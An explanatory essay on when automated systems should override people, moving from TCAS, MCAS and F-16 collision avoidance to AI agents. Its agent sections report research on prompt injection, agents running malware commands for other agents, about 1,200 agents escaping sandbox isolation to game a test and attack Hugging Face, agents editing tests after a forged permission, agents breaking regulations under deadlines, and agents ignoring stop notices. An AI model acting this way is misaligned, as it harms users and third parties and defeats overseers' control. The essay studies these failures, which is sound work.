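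The main argument for this rule is that TCAS has more current information than a controller and can act on it faster. TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. A controller also has to notice the conflict, decide what to do and instruct each crew in turn, while TCAS can give both crews coordinated instructions almost at once. By the time TCAS issues an instruction, the controller's normal methods of keeping aircraft apart have usually failed. BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that in those seconds the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS.

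A consistent rule is especially valuable when aircraft must coordinate, because a pilot who follows TCAS relies on the other aircraft's pilot to follow it too. If some pilots follow the computer and others the controller, they can't predict what the other aircraft will do. The rule therefore also binds controllers. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not issue contrary instructions, and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft separated from others until the manoeuvre is over.

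TCAS is only partly an independent check on the controller. It measures distance without using ground radar, so it kept working that night despite the maintenance in Zurich. But it gets the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, as the controller does, so a faulty altimeter could mislead both. TCAS also gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause some that would not otherwise have happened. These estimates are a strong argument for obeying TCAS as a general policy, even though the policy will fail in some cases.

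### Do pilots follow it?

Pilots comply much less reliably than the rule suggests. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied responses to "climb" instructions around Boston and reported in 2007 that only 13 per cent of pilots reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS is designed for. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Some of those who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb, so the figure overstates how many were in danger. Even so, a coordinated manoeuvre often depends on a pilot who doesn't perform it as designed.

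Some of the mistakes came from the wording of the instruction. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, European monitoring found many cases in which pilots heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. The phrase did not specify which way to adjust. The next version of the software replaced it with "level off, level off", which sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary but is hard to misunderstand.

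The new version also made it easier for TCAS to reverse its instructions when two aircraft are climbing or descending together, because pilots had manoeuvred against TCAS both at Überlingen and in a near-collision in Japan in 2001. The designers had evidently concluded that telling pilots to obey was not enough. Europe required the new version on all affected aircraft from December 2015.

Pilots have sometimes resisted TCAS collision-avoidance instructions that disrupted their flight. The FAA found that they disregarded most of the early instructions telling a descending aircraft to climb or a climbing one to descend. Its engineers changed the software to first tell both aircraft, in certain encounters, to limit their vertical speed, which the pilots were probably about to do anyway. Pilots may also hesitate because of the controller's clearance or because they fear being investigated afterwards,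 according to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. A rule that gives TCAS priority can help with both, provided that the regulator does not punish pilots for following it.

Airbus has offered another remedy since 2009: an autopilot mode that carries out TCAS instructions. The pilot can disconnect it but no longer has to start the manoeuvre by hand. This should make responses faster and more consistent, but it also brings TCAS closer to controlling the aircraft directly, which makes a false command more dangerous.

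### The software that 737 MAX crews did not know about

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a machine has direct control and a poor basis for using it. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without the pilots' approval.

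The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down shortly after take-off from Jakarta, and the captain used the electric trim switches on his control column to bring it back up. The switches interrupted MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released them because the sensor was still wrong. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

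Boeing first assessed MCAS assuming it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Some of the FAA officials responsible for certifying the aircraft did not know about the change. The assessment also didn't adequately consider that MCAS could activate repeatedly, and that several movements could add up to a much larger one.

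Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It expected crews to recognise any unwanted movement of the stabiliser and follow an existing procedure, which included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised this assumption because Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On Lion Air 610, the crew faced conflicting speed and altitude readings as well as a stall warning. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

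A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before, with the same faulty sensor and an additional pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. So a crew could disengage MCAS, but an off switch isn't much of a safeguard if the crew doesn't know what is moving the aircraft or which switch will stop it.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but knowing about it was not always enough for pilots to override it. On 10 March 2019, after another sensor failed, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-off switches, as the official procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they were not strong enough to turn the manual trim wheel. They appear to have restored electric power to get help with the trim, and MCAS activated again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

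Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and shut off if their readings disagreed. The new version activates only once each time the aircraft pitches up too far, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

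### A brief takeover in the F-16

Software on the F-16 fighter takes direct control in a much more limited way. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014 to prevent these crashes. The system continually compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it can pull up safely, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can cancel this manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick, and otherwise regains control when it ends.

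In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep, accelerating dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not respond. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness in time to fly home. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credit the system with saving at least ten pilots. Lockheed has an obvious interest in the figure, but it is difficult to see what else could have saved this pilot.

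The designers put not endangering the aircraft and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing every crash. The system therefore waits until very late to act. Acting earlier might save a few more aircraft, but it would also interrupt pilots flying low on purpose, making them more likely to switch the system off. The system depends on the map and on an accurate position, so it can't be expected to avoid a new mast missing from the map.

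### False instructions near Washington

On the morning of 1 March 2025, several airline crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received TCAS alerts about aircraft that were not there. Some broke off their landings. Later that month, Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment on a radio frequency close to the one TCAS uses. He said the FAA had warned them about the risk of interference.

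The usual exceptions to the rule gave these crews little help. A pilot may disregard an instruction after positively identifying the aircraft that caused it and confirming that it is safely clear, which is impossible if the aircraft does not exist. Failing to see an aircraft is weak evidence that none is there, because real aircraft are also hard to spot. Even if a controller reports that the radar shows no traffic, the pilot is supposed to follow TCAS. A crew that receives a convincing false instruction therefore has to obey it.

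In January 2025, five weeks before these alerts, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS. One could let an attacker make false aircraft appear on cockpit displays and possibly trigger false instructions. The other could let an attacker suppress genuine instructions on some aircraft. TCAS can't authenticate the transponder replies it receives, so it has much the same weakness as the unsigned alerts that radio stations relay. The agency said that newer equipment would remove the second weakness but that the first had no remedy yet. It thought attackers were unlikely to exploit either outside a laboratory. The events of 1 March don't contradict that judgement, since Cruz described interference from a test and not an attack, but they show that false instructions can reach several crews in one morning.

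A false instruction to climb is usually much less harmful than a missed one. The aircraft may end up a few hundred feet too high and have to attempt its landing again. TCAS also takes account of other aircraft with working transponders, which reduces the risk that avoiding a nonexistent aircraft will lead to a real collision. But if false instructions became common, pilots would have good reason to hesitate, and they would respond more slowly to genuine ones too.

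The opposite failure had occurred near the same airport on 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds beforehand but no instruction, because TCAS does not issue instructions below about 1,000 feet. The limit exists partly to prevent needless or dangerous manoeuvres close to the ground, but it also means that the rule giving TCAS priority cannot help crews on the last part of an approach.

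### When priority is defensible

TCAS and the F-16 system have a better claim to priority than MCAS had in 2018 because they act when a person has too little time to work out a better answer, or may be unable to act at all. Their software can still be wrong. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first instruction and the collision, and spent several of them disagreeing. An official who can take a week to review a computer's decision has no comparable reason to defer to it. MCAS also acted quickly, but on the two flights that crashed it was responding to a danger that did not exist.

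A machine that overrides people needs evidence that stays reliable when theirs fails and when any single part fails. TCAS meets this condition fairly well for distance but less well for altitude. MCAS failed it by relying on one sensor when the aircraft carried two. If MCAS had compared them, a disagreement would have been reason enough for it to stop, even though it couldn't have told which reading was correct.

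The task should also be narrow enough for designers to test and pilots to understand. TCAS gives vertical instructions for less than a minute and then announces "clear of conflict". The F-16 system performs one manoeuvre. MCAS was designed for a narrow purpose, but it could repeat its action with no limit on the total effect, so a safety assessment based on one small movement covered little of what it could do to an aircraft.

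When several people or machines can act on the same danger, they need an order of priority settled before it arises. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, but at Überlingen nothing coordinated TCAS with the controller. Under the rule that followed, the controller stops instructing an aircraft while its crew is following TCAS. This works only if the crew reports the manoeuvre promptly or the controller is notified automatically, so BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to the ground.

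The person must also know that the system exists and be able to stop it in the conditions where it is likely to fail. A TCAS instruction has no effect on most aircraft until a pilot moves the controls, so refusing it is easy. An F-16 pilot has an override switch within reach. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had a cut-off procedure, but one crew had never heard of the system and the other could not finish the procedure by hand.

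### The case for the pilot

Pilots have a stronger claim to final authority than the Überlingen collision alone would suggest, because they have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS can't detect an aircraft with a failed transponder, and an instruction to descend may be dangerous over rising terrain. An aircraft close to stalling may be unable to climb as ordered. The cockpit alarms for ground proximity and sudden changes in wind therefore take precedence over TCAS, and the FAA states that TCAS doesn't diminish the pilot's basic authority and responsibility for a safe flight.

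Airlines and passengers hold the captain accountable for the aircraft, so it would be unfair to deny the captain any power to refuse a command. The FAA allows refusal, but a crew that doesn't respond to an instruction takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. This is reasonable when the crew can see the other aircraft clearly in daylight, but much less reassuring at night, when the pilots may feel certain and still be unable to judge the distance.

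Keeping pilots in charge also protects against errors that the designers did not foresee. Nobody at Boeing intended MCAS to counter a crew's commands because of a bad sensor, and the pilots who flew the aircraft the night before the Lion Air crash saved it by overriding MCAS. But pilots need training, clear displays and working controls to use their authority. A rule giving them the final say would not, alone, have helped the Lion Air crew identify what was pushing the nose down.

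In its final recommendations, BFU said pilots should follow a TCAS instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This leaves room for a pilot's judgement without allowing a repeat of Überlingen. If one crew stays level instead of climbing, the other can still create most or all of the necessary separation by descending, but if both crews descend, the first can cancel out the separation the second is trying to create.

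## Do AI agents obey whoever claims authority?

Pilots can tell a TCAS instruction from a controller's order because one comes from a cockpit speaker and the other over the radio. But an AI agent receives its orders, and everything it reads while carrying them out, as one run of text, so anyone who can add to that text can try to command it. Agents don't always obey. In experiments from 2026, some models almost always followed messages that had little effect on others, and a deadline could do more than a claim of rank to make an agent break a rule.

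### One stream of text

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent's language model receives the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the email itself. Software joins them into one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to. Nothing in its design prevents it from following an instruction in the email.

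The Record gives the example of a recruitment system that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form can run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), language models have no equivalent fix because they don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that there may never be a complete fix.

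The agency suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. Suppose a company's agent is allowed to read the payroll file and send email, and a supplier sends it an invoice with an extra line asking for the salary list. If the agent replies with the list, it has stayed within its permissions. The file system and the mail server both authenticate the agent correctly, but neither can tell that the request came from the supplier. Permissions enforced outside the model can limit the damage, but they don't change how the model responds to the text.

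### Requests from other agents

Agents increasingly pass work to one another, and a model might trust a request from another agent more than a line in a document. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), using a command that would install malicious software on the agent's own computer. The first version of the paper covers 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Seven of them (41.2 per cent) ran the command when it came directly in the prompt, nine (52.9 per cent) when it came in a document they retrieved, and 14 (82.4 per cent) when another agent asked. So at least seven models refused the command in the prompt but ran it for another agent.

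A later version of the paper reports 94.4, 83.3 and 100 per cent for 18 models. The models did worse in this version, but the results give less support to the idea that agents especially trust each other, because 17 of the 18 ran the command straight from the prompt. Only one can have refused it there and then obeyed another agent. In the design first described, the receiving agent's only job was also to carry out other agents' instructions, so it may have been following its role rather than trusting a peer.

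In other experiments from 2025, hostile web pages caused groups of agents using GPT-4o to run malicious code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on which agent coordinated the group. The attacks worked even when the individual agents refused harmful requests, because one agent could pass on the page's instructions as part of the group's ordinary work.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents to study how a malicious instruction spreads. They sent one agent an instruction to cause an explosion. With no defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs on average, but in only half of the runs with GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the five models.

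Adding safety instructions to every agent's system prompt raised the average to between 87 and 88 per cent, but the agents also accepted fewer harmless requests. They accepted 87.1 per cent of odd but harmless instructions without the safety instructions and only 52.3 or 60.7 per cent with them, depending on the wording. For one version of GPT-4o, the rate fell from 91.7 to 16.7 per cent. Weather forecasters face a similar trade-off between missed floods and false alarms when they choose a threshold for warnings.

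The researchers also tried giving agents a false memory of having safely dealt with a malicious request. The better of two versions avoided the trade-off, raising survival to 90 per cent with no measurable loss of cooperation. This is perhaps because a worked example shows a model more clearly what to refuse than a general warning does. However, the researchers ran each combination of model and defence only 36 times, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results on hijacked groups and requests between agents also come from models that companies have since replaced. Later experiments with newer models address related questions, but their designs differ too much for them to count as replications.

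### Trusting a label

Many agent teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to subagents and decides whose answer to act on. It may have little information about a subagent beyond a label that gives its model's name or shows whether the two share a model family. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these labels are misleading. In each team, three subagents worked for the user and a fourth had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, acted as orchestrators.

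The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the labels gave the true model families and in 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. The gap was much smaller for the team's final actions, which followed the risky answer in 18.1 per cent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed ones. The paper attributes such differences to the labels alone, but in its printed examples the underlying models change along with the labels, so the models may account for part of the difference.

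On average, orchestrators also kept acting on the risky answer in 72 per cent of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. However, only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs ended with the risky subagent still in charge after a contradiction, an average of about 48 for each of the 16 combinations of model and software. More often, contradicting evidence was missing altogether, as it was in 73.2 per cent of tasks when the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult and in 48.8 per cent even when it had to consult all four.

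Corrections were more effective when they came early or from another model family. In tasks where the orchestrator consulted everyone, the risk spread in 13.4 per cent of cases if the correction came before the first action and 56.5 per cent if it came afterwards. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 3.3 per cent of tasks after a correction from another model family, compared with 24 per cent after one from the same family.

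With MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator, the obvious remedy of authenticating the labels raised the final harm score in all three software setups, in one of them from 17.6 to 24.1 (higher is worse). Proof that the labels were genuine may have made the risky subagent more credible, although a genuine label shows only which model gave an answer, not whether the answer is right. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 measures compared, but the final harm score rose slightly in two of the three setups, so the evidence that hiding labels prevents damage is weaker than that count suggests.

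### Agents on a message board

Agents can check what other agents tell them if they have access to the evidence. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave teams of three agents a software fault to repair and a shared message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code themselves before acting on it, which was easy because all three had access to the same code. Teams that mixed models from three companies found a contradiction built into the task in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams using a single model. Chance could account for the difference.

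A message board also connected OpenAI agents in July 2026, this time without permission. The agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) visited OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour for the evaluation group METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used the board from separate sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them apart. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

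Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although it refers to "thousands" of agents, which is more than the investigators counted. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from an Argentine defence university, says about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, so nobody had given any of them authority over the others. Evidently, messages can coordinate agents without such authority when the messages help with a goal the agents already share.

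At least one agent refused to join the attack after judging that another agent had uploaded malicious data, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. About 500 others also took no part, but that alone doesn't show that they objected.

### Managers, peers and deadlines

Commands from people inside a company can be harder for an agent to judge than hostile text, because the sender often has some real authority. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant. An employee needed toner, and the system prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered in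 two. They varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

Depending on the model, the assistant chose a certified vendor in 43.5 to 89.5 per cent of runs. The lower figures overstate how often the models broke the rules, because in a third of the combinations the prompt said that certification wasn't mandatory. When certification was plainly required and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 per cent of runs.

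Mentioning a small fine could reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the extra cost of the cheapest certified vendor, so breaking the rule and risking an audit cost less on average than complying. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents picked up their children late more often once there was a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

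The researchers then tested pressure from inside the company, using a version of the prompt that stated the regulation as a fact rather than a command. When a manager had authorised staff to use any vendor, compliance with the regulation fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A cost-cutting policy from the board lowered compliance further, with five models complying in at most 4 per cent of runs, whatever the fine. The assistants were accepting orders from real superiors who lacked the authority to give them, since a manager or a board can set a budget but can't waive a state regulation.

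Information about peers also affected the models, although peers had no authority over them. Compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini when the models were told that another company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a clear effect on only two models, reducing their compliance by 41 and 28 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that the models treated both kinds of news as evidence about the risk of punishment, but they may also have been copying their peers.

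Deadlines had the most consistent effect. When the employee said the purchase was urgent and the fine was small, no model complied in more than 9 per cent of runs. Some models had rarely complied even without the deadline, including Grok, which did so in only 8 per cent of runs. But GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.5 Flash had each complied in at least 84 per cent of runs, and their rates fell to 9 per cent and zero respectively.

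The deadline was a real constraint, because certified vendors took at least five days longer to deliver than the fastest uncertified ones. A good assistant might have told the employee that no lawful vendor could deliver in time. The researchers excluded runs in which the model named no vendor, so an assistant that referred the problem to a person would not have counted as complying. In the experiment, models choosing a vendor in a hurry set the rule aside, but the results may exaggerate how often they would do so if they had an easy way to report the conflict.

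Some models resisted a blunt claim of authority better than a deadline. When the employee wrote that they knew the regulation and were "making the call", Qwen complied in only 12 per cent of runs. GPT-OSS complied in 67 per cent, which fits poorly with Okamoto and colleagues' conclusion that current models resist explicit defiance reasonably well.

### A forged permission

The managers in the purchasing experiment worked for the same company as the assistant. Zhang instead tested permission from a source that could not be verified, using the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent worked alone to fix a real software bug, but one of the tests contained an error that made every correct fix fail. The system prompt prohibited changes to the tests. In some runs, the first message included a note signed "principal" that gave the agent permission to change them.

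Claude did not change a test in any run. GPT-5.6 Sol changed one in two of seven runs with the forged note when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none of seven when changing a file took more effort. Gemini changed a test in one of five runs, under a different system prompt, and restored it on the next turn. None of the models changed a test after hearing that another agent had done so, even when that agent had gone unpunished.

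These groups are too small to show how much the editing tools mattered. Even if the tools made no difference, both of Sol's changes would fall in the same group of seven nearly half the time. The lack of changes in the runs about other agents is somewhat more informative because it held across all three models, although some of those groups had only two or three runs.

Accepting the note was also not clearly foolish, since it arrived in the user's message and people sometimes relax their own rules. But the agent could not authenticate it, so the safest response was to ask. Under the stricter system prompt, Claude reported the conflict to a person in all 13 of its runs with the forged note. Sol never did so in its runs with the note, though in one it looked through the software's public history before deciding what to do.

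### The partner and the client

A superior has more room to influence an agent when the task calls for professional judgement than when a fixed rule applies. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested twelve setups of models from four families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in the role of a senior associate on an audit. In one case, the agent estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for bills its customers would not pay. The company's books showed $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. Someone then told the agent that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason.

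Wang measured each change as a share of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. A challenge from the engagement partner, who leads the audit, shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve setups. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the figure, the challenge moved Opus's estimate by 4.7 per cent of the gap, Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 24.1 per cent and that of one Google Gemma 4 setup by 66.9 per cent. In the unpaid-bills case, 24.1 per cent would be about $265,000. Astra's shift of 1.4 per cent was small enough to be chance.

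Rank explains only part of this. A fellow associate shifted the average in seven setups, and so did a reviewer from another firm, who had no authority over the agent. Opus, Sonnet and the GPT-6 models never lowered their estimates when the client's chief financial officer called them too high. Unlike the outside reviewer, the financial officer had an interest in a lower figure, which suggests that a challenger's motives affected the models more than rank did.

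The agents revised their estimates less when the partner hinted at a promotion or the financial officer hinted at a job, and they described the offer as a threat to their independence. An openly improper message may be easy for a model to recognise, whereas a plain "too high" from the partner resembles ordinary supervision.

The partner is entitled to supervise the work and ask for another look, so deferring is not always wrong. But if the associate changes its estimate because of an unexplained objection, the firm loses a second opinion while appearing to have one. When the GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates, they almost always moved towards the more cautious figure. That protects against a partner who wants to make the client's accounts look better than they are, but someone can still change the estimate without evidence.

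A model is unlikely to give way out of embarrassment at refusing someone to their face, though this may explain much human obedience. Wang mentions research suggesting that models learn to agree with users because the preferences used in their training reward agreement. But this alone would make a model agree with the client as readily as with the partner, and most of these setups did not.

### Ranking instructions by source

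Developers train models to rank instructions by source, which is meant to give them a more reliable way to decide which ones to obey. The company's system prompt normally ranks highest, followed by the user's request, then text from web pages, documents and tools. Zhang credits the formal version of this idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues.

The training uses examples in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If the system prompt forbids sharing salaries and an invoice contains a request for the salary list, the model should process the invoice and ignore the request. It should still follow legitimate user requests when there is no conflict. After enough examples, the model should apply the same priorities to messages it has never seen.

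This training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee it, because the messages still reach the model as one sequence of text. Ranking also can't settle a conflict between instructions of the same rank. Okamoto and colleagues put both the regulation and an instruction to be conscious of costs in the system prompt, so the model could not have used their source to decide which to follow. The model also had to understand that state law limits what an employer can order.

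OpenAI says it trained GPT-OSS to rank instructions, and the model was among the most compliant in the purchasing experiment. Its compliance still fell to 9 per cent under a deadline, so such training doesn't guarantee compliance. How much the training helped is unclear from this one model, because GPT-OSS differs from the others in many ways.

In tests by Okamoto and colleagues, a system prompt instruction to follow all applicable laws and regulations, regardless of what the user asked, increased compliance much more in some models than in others. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees, with either no fine or a small one, compliance rose by 76 percentage points for Grok, 24 for GPT-OSS and only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. GPT-OSS had less room to improve because it already complied in 72 per cent of runs without the instruction, but GLM started at 8 per cent and stayed below 15.

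The mandate was least reliable under a deadline. With a small fine, Qwen returned to 100 per cent compliance, but no other model exceeded 45 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 stayed at zero. A company that tested the mandate only against employees claiming special authority could easily conclude that it worked.

It may help to tell an agent what to do about a conflict as well as which rule to follow. In Zhang's experiment, Claude at first reported the faulty test to a person in every run with the forged note. When a prompt told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, Claude stopped without reporting the fault in all seven of these runs. The tests were safe either way, but with that prompt Claude didn't tell anyone that someone had forged a permission.

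Asking a model to check its decision can also help. When the employee in the purchasing experiment asked "can you double-check that?", most models that had chosen a certified vendor kept that choice, and many that had broken the rule corrected themselves. GLM, however, tended to abandon compliant choices and keep noncompliant ones. The question contained no new evidence or claim of rank, so the improvement must have come from the models reconsidering a rule they already had.

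### Notices to keep out or stop

An agent that ignored every instruction below the system prompt would be safe from many attacks, but it would also ignore legitimate warnings from the computer it was working on. Munirathinam tested whether agents respect such warnings by having a server tell them that automated access was prohibited. The agents had working credentials and a harmless task, checking free disk space, so the notice was their only reason to stop.

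GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, usually failed to connect to the server, so its runs are little evidence about obedience. These are older models, and newer ones may respond differently. The agents distinguished a prohibition from milder notices. None withdrew when the server only issued a warning or asked them to slow down, but none passed the warning on to a person either, so it had no visible effect.

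In a smaller test, the system prompt included a claim that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still withdrew every time. If the claim was true, GPT-4o was right to proceed, and ranking instructions by source would also place the system prompt above the server's notice. Claude Code's response would protect a server from an agent with a false authorisation, but would also let a hostile server turn away an agent with a genuine one.

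Stopping an agent mid-task proved harder. Munirathinam asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to check a server's health and, after their first or second command, sent a notice to stop. Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs, and they ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task.

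An agent that overlooks a stop notice in a command's output may be treating that output as data, as training against prompt injection encourages. That doesn't excuse continuing after the agent has acknowledged the message. Munirathinam attributes this to a drive to complete the task that outweighed the request. But Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none.

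Because asking agents to stop was unreliable, Munirathinam also tested a program around the agent that ended its run as soon as the stop notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, which mainly confirms that the program worked, since the models had no opportunity to continue. When agents had to decide for themselves on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. The program shares a weakness with Poland's trains, because the notice it looks for carries no proof of origin. Anyone who can insert the right line into a command's output can stop the agent.

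## Can a human reviewer serve as an independent check?

When an AI agent reports a suspicious command to a person, as Claude did with the forged permission, that person has to decide whether the command is valid. Armies, courts and welfare agencies also ask people to approve or reject what a machine recommends. To be an independent check, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the machine, time to examine it, the competence to judge it and the freedom to refuse without risking punishment. The reviewers in the best-known military cases, including the Soviet officer who got the answer right, lacked at least one of these.

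### Five missiles on a screen

The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* records that in the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite network that watched American missile fields for launches. A siren sounded as the system reported a missile. Petrov at first assumed the computer had malfunctioned, but the siren kept sounding until the system had reported five launches, according to Todd DePastino of the Veterans Breakfast Club. Petrov was supposed to alert headquarters at once. Headquarters would alert the general staff, who would ask the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to approve a counterattack.

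The warning looked convincing. More than two dozen levels of security were meant to prevent false alarms, and Petrov wasn't sure that all of them could fail together. All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who 'Saved The World'* quotes him telling TIME in 2015 that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". He also couldn't look for the missiles himself. Soviet early-warning radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon, so a real missile would have had to fly for several more minutes before they picked it up. An empty radar screen was therefore little evidence of a false alarm.

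Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. In 1999 he told The Washington Post that nobody would begin a war by firing just five missiles. DePastino adds that the Soviet Union had rushed the computer system into service. Petrov reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches.

His reasoning was independent of the satellites but far from conclusive. He could not rule out that the United States had launched a few missiles by accident, or had fired a small number at Soviet commanders before a larger attack. An earlier American false alarm had been easier to resolve because radar and satellite reports showed that no strike was under way, according to an account published by the National Security Archive.

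Passing the warning on would have been safer for Petrov's career. He told the BBC that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". He didn't report one, and by his own account his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log. A report would not have launched Soviet missiles by itself, because people above him made that decision, but they would have had even less time than he did. According to Russia Matters, Petrov said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

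### An alarm that is almost always wrong

The rarity of nuclear attacks was another reason to doubt the warning, because it makes most alarms false even when the system is very accurate. Suppose that one reading in a million is taken during an attack, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and sounds falsely in 0.1 per cent of quiet readings. Out of a billion readings, 1,000 would be taken during an attack, and the system would sound in 990 of them. It would also sound falsely about a million times, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

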